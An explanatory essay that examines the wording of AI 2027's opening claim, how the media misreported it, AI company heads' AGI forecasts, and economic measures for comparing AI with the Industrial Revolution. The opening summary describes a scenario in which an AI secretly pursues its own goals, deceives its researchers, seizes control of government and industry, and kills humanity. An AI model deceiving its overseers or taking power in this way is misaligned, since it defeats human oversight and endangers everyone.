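# AI 2027's opening claim that superhuman AI will exceed the Industrial Revolution

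## Read the opening sentence as it was published

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published it on 3 April 2025 as its first major work. Five people signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the organisation, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who at the time ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, specialised in forecasting AI chip production. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these four wrote the content and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier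 style. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and gifts from one large donor provide most of the organisation's funding.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up the company's own AI research. Each generation helps build the next, and within 2027 the company goes from automated coding to AI far more capable than any human. China steals one of the models and stays a few months behind. That autumn, researchers find signs that the newest system has its own goals and is deceiving them, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must choose whether to continue or slow down. The AI Futures Project wrote an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, the AI gains control of government and industry, then kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches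 to a design that people can monitor and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Prosperity follows, but a very small group holds the power.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens with this sentence: "We predict that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will ..."

### Two editions

The opening sentence has the same wording on the website and in the PDF, but the surrounding text differs. On the website, Kokotajlo and colleagues then introduce the scenario as their "best guess about what that might look like" and list what went into it: trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The company heads' predictions appear further down, under the heading "What is this?".

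In the PDF, Kokotajlo and colleagues follow the opening claim immediately with the forecasts by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within five years. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. They then warn against dismissing such talk, because "it is not just hype", and call it "strikingly plausible that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade". They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A little later, they concede that "much of this is guesswork".

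The original website also includes the passage about hype, in a footnote, so the two editions differ on this point only in emphasis. That difference affects how the claim comes across, because in the PDF the three executives look like the evidence for it. But according to AI 2027, they predicted when AGI will arrive, which doesn't establish whether its effects would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution.

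### The phrases one by one

**"Superhuman AI"** is undefined in the sentence. When Filan (2026) asked Lifland in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, why the scenario has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, Lifland first asked which kind he meant, since the answer depends on the milestone. The scenario contains four milestones that could qualify, and the AI Futures Project dates all of them to 2027. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) took the first milestone as given, held the computing power for training fixed, and estimated when the others would follow.

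| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Median forecast, with 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | (taken as given) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
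| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Which row the reader picks makes a large difference. In the story, the superhuman coder gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at thirty times human speed. This only quadruples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms, because experiments still take time and someone still has to decide which ones to run. The company keeps the system in-house, so it has little effect on the outside world. The changes that could rival industrialisation, such as robot factories that build more robot factories, come after the last row. "Superhuman AI" in the opening claim therefore makes most sense as superintelligence, or something close to it. Read strictly, the phrase also excludes the economic effects of ordinary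 AI in the meantime, however large they are.

The 80% interval in the last row ends after 2100, which leaves at least a one in ten chance that superintelligence won't arrive this century, even if the superhuman coder had arrived on schedule. The estimate assumes fixed computing power, so it is more cautious than a forecast of the real world would be, but the authors' own estimate does allow for a delay that long.

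**"Over the next decade"** runs from April 2025 to about April 2035. The impact has to occur by then, so the AI has to come earlier. If a superintelligence were first switched on in January 2035, its impact would have to exceed the Industrial Revolution's within about three months for the prediction to hold.

**"Impact"** could be measured by output, living standards, population, or who holds power, and these can move in different directions. The opening claim doesn't specify a measure, or whether the impact is good or bad. The race ending, in which nobody is left alive, would satisfy the claim at least as well as the slowdown ending, in which people grow rich. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is not a promise of prosperity. In another of the original footnotes, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope that what they depict does not happen. They disagreed about how bad it would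 be. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of people) killing everyone below 50%, while many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

"We predict" gives no probability, and the "will" that follows is firmer than the "could" and "plausible" in the PDF's next paragraph. It is also firmer than the underlying modelling. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement that estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, assumes that neither governments nor the companies themselves slow the work down and that supply chains are not disrupted. The opening sentence mentions none of these conditions. The closest thing to a probability is in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), an essay Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen later wrote with two of their critics. The three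 think it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within the next decade. "More likely than not" is probably the fairest reading of "we predict", and it is much weaker than "will".

AI 2027 offers Kokotajlo's record as a reason to take its predictions seriously. In a 2021 essay on the years to 2026, he anticipated export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step in text. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also lists misses, including a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came. The record is impressive for its date, but it covers years when AI was still well short of superhuman, so it tests a different kind of prediction.

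### What the wording leaves open

Did the authors predict that superhuman AI will come, or only what it will do if it comes? The grammar allows both. On the conditional reading a sceptic about timelines could agree with every word, and the argument would be purely about how much a superintelligence could change in a few years. On the unconditional reading the authors are making two bets at once, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives a 70% chance to superhuman AI arriving early enough, and an 80% chance to its impact then exceeding the Industrial Revolution's, should give the whole claim 56%. (Those figures are only an illustration.)

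The context favours the unconditional reading. AI 2027 says "will be", follows this in the PDF with predictions of when AGI will arrive, and has a year in its title. A conditional forecast would also have little need for its own deadline. Anyone who defends the claim on the conditional reading is defending something easier to support than what most readers will have understood.

The comparison is also ambiguous. The Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production and sustained economic growth that began in Britain in the later 18th century, took generations and then spread across the world. The sentence could be comparing ten years of AI with the Industrial Revolution's whole impact or with ten years of it. The second claim is much weaker, since it requires only that the decade to 2035 bring faster change than any one decade of early industrial Britain. Read literally, the sentence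 makes the first claim, because "over the next decade" applies only to AI. That reading also fits the scenario, in which economic growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold within a few years. A reader still has to decide which effects to include in the whole impact, because much of modern life is in some sense an effect of the Industrial Revolution.

### The claim without the story

The opening claim is separate from the scenario, but the two are easy to confuse, and critics of one often think they have answered the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as "one of many possible futures". The claim doesn't depend on OpenBrain, the Chinese theft or the committee vote. If a company in Shenzhen built a superintelligence in 2030 that obeyed its makers and had ended poverty and most disease by 2034, the scenario would be wrong in nearly every detail, but the claim would very likely be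 true.

A detailed story will almost certainly get some details wrong. Ten independent events that each have an 80% chance of happening will all happen only about 11% of the time. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to get the large features right, then filled in specifics they knew to be unlikely. One example was the exact goals the AI acquires, to which he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20%. A wrong detail is therefore very weak evidence against the opening claim.

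Conversely, the vividness of the story is not evidence for the claim. The AI Futures Project calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows". It also runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario, which starts in April 2027 because, it says, that is the last point at which the story feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Nearly everything in the story that could exceed the Industrial Revolution happens after that point. The claim and the later part of the story also both depend on the idea that AI which automates AI research will improve very fast, so an objection to that idea weakens both.

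### The year in the title

The claim does not depend on 2027 either. In the scenario, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during that year. The AI Futures Project considered it plausible that this could happen up to about five times slower or faster. At five times slower, it would take five years and finish around the end of 2031, still within the decade.

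Many readers still took the title as a date, and on 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying that they do not know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median year is the one by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The median is later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining half thinly over the following decades. The modal year is 2027, but the total probability doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029.

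The note was consistent with the original website, where a footnote already said that the scenario depicted "something like our mode" and that the median was somewhat later. Alexander was more candid in his Astral Codex Ten post. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. But few people read footnotes, and Lifland admitted to Filan that the title had helped focus attention on the date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says newspapers wrongly implied that the team had been confident of 2027, and made a modest revision look large by comparing its old modal year with its new medians. The same post acknowledges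 that the team had not reported its old medians very prominently.

Asterisk gives those medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen, though the authors have since revised them. They refer to strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts and acts on its own at least as well as top humans and does nearly everything they do faster and cheaper. Counted from mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median left almost seven years before the decade ends in April 2035. Lifland's and Larsen's, counted from mid-2031, left less than four, and in that time strong AGI would still have to become superintelligence and then change the world by more than the Industrial Revolution did. Because these are medians, Lifland and Larsen gave even odds that strong AGI would arrive later than that, leaving less time or none.

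## Check the wording and the company heads' predictions

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Gary Marcus wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a critical essay from around May 2025, that the American vice president, JD Vance, claimed to have read AI 2027.

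People who quoted the opening sentence generally quoted it accurately. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, quoted it word for word and added that "you don't need to agree with the authors to be sobered by it". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Manuel also quoted it exactly in a post recommending the scenario to newcomers and sceptics. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), a newsletter about AI, offered it to non-technical readers as a summary of AI 2027, acknowledging that this meant "obviously incurring some unfairness". The unfairness is considerable, because the sentence omits that everyone is killed in one of the scenario's two endings.

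### Where the wording changes

The errors came from paraphrasing. Marcus, who thinks the claim is asserted without argument, put quotation marks around "superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed the Industrial Revolution". He left out "the impact of", so his version compares a technology with a historical event. Most readers will still understand the claim, but Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't write that sentence, and anyone who copies it from Marcus will misquote them.

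Omitting "superhuman" does more harm. In an undated summary, the AI company Fractal asked whether "artificial intelligence" could exceed the impact of the Industrial Revolution within the next decade. That wording covers chatbots and coding assistants already in use, so a reader may judge the claim by the wrong technology. AI News, also in an undated article, dropped both "superhuman" and the decade, and told readers they were likely "on the cusp of a transformation bigger than the Industrial Revolution", a prediction that can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline. The article also understated the AI 2027 authors' confidence, reporting that they do not consider the scenario the most likely one, although they had called it their best guess.

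The only example of the comparison itself moving to 2027 is a weak one, an undated post on a personal blog. *What if Superhuman AI Arrives This Decade?* tied the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to a superhuman AI "emerging by 2027". Kokotajlo had made this mistake easy by telling the New York Times, in the week of publication, that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The Star reprinted the column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*. He gave no probability, and his own median at the time was 2028. His remark was about when AI will surpass people, whereas the opening claim is about its effect on the world by 2035.

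### "End humanity in 2027"

The worst distortion appeared in January 2026, after the team had published a new forecasting model with later dates. The American business magazine Inc. ran the headline *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* over an article that began, "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027."

Kokotajlo had not predicted that AI would kill humanity in 2027. In the scenario this happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Inc. presented that ending as a forecast and dated it three years earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also compared predicting how superhuman AI in 2027 would go to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and called the task impossible.

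The Guardian was more careful. Its headline used the phrase "possible destruction of humanity" and gave no year. In the opening, reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, its reporter called AI 2027 a scenario but described only the fatal ending. The AI Futures Project included the Guardian in its complaint about newspapers. It added that the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror had taken dates from the new model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when the default settings were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

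Kokotajlo himself had voiced the fear of extinction that the press reported, telling the New York Times columnist in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. But that estimate had no timeframe, and it is separate from the opening claim. The reports of a delay are also out of date. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Kokotajlo put more than 50% on AI improving itself past every human expert before 2029 and expected superintelligence in 2027.

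### Three interviews from January 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each predicted AGI "within the next 5 years", which means by April 2030 if counted from publication. They linked each company's name to an interview or report from January 2025.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the vaguest prediction. In a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January, as Time reported, he said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term". OpenAI measures progress on a five-level scale, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that some people would call each of those levels AGI. OpenAI usually defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

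Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more exact. On 23 January he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away". He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and said that current models still lacked some of them, including long-term memory and hierarchical planning. AI could already play Go at world-champion level, but his benchmark was whether it could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

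Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not use the term AGI in the remarks that other outlets quoted from his Wall Street Journal interview. Speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, he said he was "relatively confident" that the next two to three years would bring models "better than almost all humans at almost everything", according to TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'*. Windows Central quoted a more hesitant passage, in which he said he didn't know whether it would happen in 2027 and it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) also reported his doubt about the year, but its headline left that doubt out and gave 2027.

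"AGI will arrive within the next 5 years" is a fair summary of the three predictions' timing, but "will" overstates the company heads' confidence. All three gave ranges that end before April 2030, and the longest, Hassabis's, ends in January 2030. But Altman and Hassabis both said "probably", and Amodei was only relatively confident. It is fair to call Amodei's milestone AGI, because being better than almost everyone at almost everything is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. Still, the three agree less than they seem to, since a system could do most economically valuable work, and so count as AGI for OpenAI, while failing Hassabis's relativity test.

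In December 2024, Time reported, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long stretch between it and superintelligence. He had also written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". If that means two or three thousand, it is about five and a half to eight years. His statement about superintelligence is more useful for judging the opening claim, which concerns superhuman AI, but "possible" is weaker than "probably".

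### What the three have said since

Hassabis's prediction moved later within months. In WIRED's *The Big Interview*, also from 2025, he gave "maybe" a 50% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years, which puts his median year between 2030 and 2035. Early in 2026 he gave Kantrowitz the same five-to-ten-year estimate, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

Amodei's prediction has hardly changed. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one to two years away. His broader forecast was that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continued, which he said was not certain.

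Altman moved his prediction earlier. In August 2026 he said OpenAI might have an internal AGI-level system by the end of the year, according to the Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*.

| | January 2025 | Dates implied | 2026 | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AGI, probably in Trump's term | By January 2029 | AGI-level system inside OpenAI, possibly by year's end | By December 2026 |
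| Hassabis | AGI, probably in 3–5 years | January 2028 to January 2030 | AGI in 5–10 years | Early 2031 to early 2036 |
| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2–3 years | January 2027 to January 2028 | More capable than everyone, possibly in 1–2 years | January 2027 to January 2028 |

The sentence about the company heads is therefore out of date. Five years from December 2026 is December 2031, and most of Hassabis's range falls after that. Part of it falls after April 2035, when the decade in the opening claim ends.

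In his latest remarks, on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too quickly for people to control or understand it. It has no agreed threshold, so his remark can't count as a dated forecast of AGI. He also said he was not very confident that AI could be left to improve itself without anything going wrong for people, and that the process would need limits on its speed and extent.

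In the same month, he spoke of a "new renaissance" in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026) summarised the podcast as likening the change more to a new Renaissance than to the Industrial Revolution. This comparison describes the kind of change but not its size, so it neither supports nor undermines the opening claim.

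### Do they gain by saying it?

Company heads have a financial incentive to predict imminent AGI, because such forecasts help them raise money. Marcus extends this objection to AI 2027 itself, which he calls practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Time, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year in January 2025 and expected no profit until 2029. The term AGI also had financial consequences in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Hassabis has made part of the objection himself, warning against using AGI as a marketing term.

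Altman's call for limits fits the marketing explanation less well, although warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it. Motives are hard to determine from outside, and it is easier to check whether the forecasts came true.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

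Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Academic researchers and superforecasters were further off than chief executives, who have much more to gain from hype.

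That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the leaders' forecasts as sales talk, but it supports their AGI dates less well, because Todd's rule of thumb that six-month forecasts take "six to 18 months" can be applied to longer forecasts in two ways. If the leaders run up to a year late, Hassabis's original range ends in January 2031 and the other two end sooner. If things take up to three times as long as they say, his range stretches to 2040, Altman's to 2037 and Amodei's to 2034, and the first two of those dates fall after the opening claim's deadline.

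The leaders have also predicted economic impact less accurately than capabilities. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. But Altman had thought disruption would follow very quickly once GPT-4 existed, in 2023, according to an August 2026 report on the French site Developpez.com headlined *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux* ("I think I was wrong, we were all too ambitious"). It didn't, and he blamed the inertia of the economy. This error is more worrying for the opening claim, which requires the impact as well as the AI to arrive by 2035.

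### How to quote the claim

An accurate citation quotes the whole sentence, including "impact", "superhuman" and "over the next decade", and dates it to April 2025. It leaves out 2027 and the end of humanity, which belong to the scenario. The company heads' predictions are evidence only about timing. In January 2025 all three thought that AGI, or something close to it, would probably arrive within five years, and Hassabis has since said five to ten. If there is no room for that much detail, the *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* provides a shorter wording: "some" leaders suggest that AI matching human intelligence "could" arrive in less than five years.

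## Work out what would exceed the Industrial Revolution

The opening claim doesn't specify a measure of impact, so a reader has to choose one. Karnofsky (2016) had already used the comparison in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that causes a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. This was the kind of AI that most concerned Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker where he worked. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more.

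Karnofsky admitted that this rough definition left a lot to individual judgment, and added more specific tests. AI passes one of them if it can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. That is easier to check, but AI could pass it before much had changed, because it tests only what AI can do. In 2019, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* still called it "far from obvious" what a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would be. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people misunderstood the rough definition, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was so common.

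Hassabis told the podcast 20VC that he sometimes quantifies AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", unfolding over a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He repeated the comparison, qualified with "could", in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June. Taken literally, it means a hundred times as much change per year, though he didn't say what kind of change. He predicts a larger but later impact than AI 2027 does. In early 2026 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, so the decade of change following its arrival would end between 2041 and 2046.

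### How large was it?

GDP per head in England rose only slightly between 1760 and 1800, according to LSE (2022). It then grew by 32% between 1800 and 1850, according to AIER, an American free-market think tank. That is a little over half a percent a year. Britain's population roughly doubled between the censuses of 1801 and 1851, so total output grew about 2.6-fold.

Income overstates how much better life became. AIER also describes a broader measure of welfare, by the economic historians Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong, which fell somewhat in the late 18th century before rising 39% by 1850. Health varied greatly from place to place. Around 1840, life expectancy at birth was 45 years in rural Surrey and 25 in Manchester, according to the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*

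For the world as a whole, almost all of the gains came later. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world GDP per head, in 1990 dollars adjusted for prices. These range from about $90 to $200 between ancient times and 1800, then rise to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. That is about a 33-fold rise in two centuries, and nearly a tenfold rise in the 20th century alone. *The Great Enrichment*, a book chapter on growth since 1750, quotes a lower estimate, that income per head has risen "by a factor of 15 or 20" since the 18th century.

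Muehlhauser also looked at average life expectancy, which probably fluctuated between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation and had risen by about 36 years by 2000. According to HumanProgress, it is now 72, and the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from 90% in 1820 to under 10%. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* disputes that extreme poverty was nearly universal before the 19th century. If the 90% figure is too high, industrialisation reduced poverty by less than the usual account implies.

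Muehlhauser assumed that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the break in these trends, but thought the assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. Anyone who uses the modern figures as the standard for comparison is making the same assumption.

### Fitting the rise into ten years

To fit a given rise into ten years, annual growth has to equal the tenth root of the multiple, minus one:

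g = M^(1/10) − 1

For a tenfold rise, M is 10 and its tenth root is about 1.26, so the economy has to grow by about 26% a year. A doubling requires growth of 7% a year, a fivefold rise 17% and a fourteenfold rise 30%. The historical figures translate as follows.

| Rise to match within ten years | Multiple | Annual growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| British income per head, 1800–1850 | 1.3 | 3% |
| World income per head, 1800–1850 | 1.5 | 4% |
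| British total output, 1800–1850 | 2.6 | 10% |
| World income per head, 1800–1900 | 3.4 | 13% |
| Income per head since the 18th century (*The Great Enrichment*) | 15–20 | 31–35% |
| World income per head, 1800–2000 (DeLong) | 33 | 42% |

The required growth rate ranges from 3% to 42%, so the answer depends largely on the choice of measure. The threshold in the first row is too low. As Kokotajlo and colleagues mention, fast-developing countries such as China have sometimes doubled their economies in less than a decade, and nobody would say that those decades each exceeded the Industrial Revolution. The threshold in the last row may be too high, because it attributes all income growth up to 2000 to the Industrial Revolution, including growth from antibiotics and computers.

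Read literally, AI 2027's opening claim compares a decade of AI with the Industrial Revolution's whole impact, most of which came after 1850 and outside Britain. A tenfold rise in world income per head is a reasonable bar. It is about three times what the world had gained by 1900, but less than the usual estimates of the total gain. A reader could also defend fivefold or twentyfold, as long as they choose before looking at the forecasts.

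A tenfold rise in a decade comes close to what economists call explosive growth, which is far faster than any on record. They often set the threshold at 30% a year for the world economy. Ten years at that rate would multiply output by about fourteen, close to the lower estimate for the whole rise since the 18th century.

Measures of wellbeing are harder to compare because some have a ceiling. If less than 10% of humanity is now in extreme poverty, AI can't reduce the share by another 80 percentage points, so a reader who insists on that measure has ruled out a positive version of the claim in advance. To match the earlier gain in life expectancy, AI would have to raise the world average from 72 to about 108.

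### The growth in the scenario

In the race ending, GDP growth is "stratospheric" by mid-2028, and the United States and China are setting up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and instructs the workers. Most of the new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year even without trading with the rest of the world.

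Kokotajlo and colleagues based the doubling time on physical comparisons. A modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, so they guessed that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences could reproduce itself at least as fast. They thought a year might be far too slow, since plants and insects can double in weeks. They acknowledged that this is hard to predict, comparing it to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars.

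By their figures, the world economy now doubles about every twenty years, or grows about 3.5% a year. The roughly thirtyfold acceleration in the story would raise that to about 110% a year. At that rate a tenfold rise takes just over three years, so the acceleration could begin as late as the start of 2032 and still produce a tenfold rise by April 2035.

That calculation applies the growth rate to the whole economy, but a robot economy would start as a small part of it. If it made up 1% of world output at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, it would need nearly seven years to match the rest, by which time the decade would be over. If it started at 10%, it would need a little over three. The claim therefore depends on how quickly AI could take over existing factories, as well as on how fast robots can build more robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare taking over factories to the conversion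 of car factories to aircraft production in the Second World War, and expect superintelligences to do it faster.

### What forecasters expect

Economists do not expect anything like this. The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It collected forecasts for the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people at AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on it. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts invited completed it, so the sample may not be typical.

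The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen if AI progress were "rapid", with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and cutting years of research to months or days. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
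|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Ten years of 3.5% annual growth would make the economy 41% larger, which roughly matches Britain's gain in income per head between 1800 and 1850. A tenfold rise would take about 45 years even at the AI experts' 5.3%.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Convincing an economist of AI 2027's timeline may therefore not convince them of its opening claim. But the survey's rapid scenario stops short of superintelligence, and the researchers told respondents that it described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. The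 survey is therefore strong evidence that economists doubt the claim, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

Economic models give a wider range because their assumptions differ about how much human work AI can replace. In their review of earlier research, Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that near-term AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At the other extreme, Korinek modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Ten years of that growth would raise productivity about fivefold. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

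*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares two modelled scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more copies of it. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying the uncertain assumptions each time.

Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points, which is the report's headline figure. A few extreme runs raise the Agent World average. Its median was 4.6%, and in about 2% of runs it grew more slowly than Tool World. In most runs, the gap took 10 to 15 years to open, which puts it between 2035 and 2040, too late to support the opening claim.

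Sytsma warns against treating these figures as predictions. Some of the assumptions, including when AI could start replicating itself and how quickly, have no historical data behind them. The model produces explosive growth only if AI takes over nearly all research. In these extreme runs, which resemble AI 2027, AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and Agent World's growth advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045.

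### Effects measured so far

Todd found that AI had not had a large effect on output or employment by late 2026. American GDP growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. Business use of AI is growing quickly from a small base. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, which is less than a thousandth of world output, although customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it.

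The clearest sign of a possible effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI, so something else may explain it. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

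These figures don't refute a claim about superhuman AI, because the AI behind them was not superhuman. But the longer growth stays normal, the faster it must be later to reach a tenfold increase by April 2035. In December 2026, with almost none of that increase achieved, reaching it would take growth of about 32% a year instead of 26%. If growth stayed normal until April 2031, it would take about 78% a year after that.

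### What output statistics miss

GDP measures what people produce and sell, so it can miss a transformation that happens mostly in laboratories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they compress the century from 1925 into ten years. The first Moon landing would come in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

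The argument starts with the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability has been growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, a system of that ability needs roughly a tenth as much computing power to run, and the available computing power increases 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to AI's.

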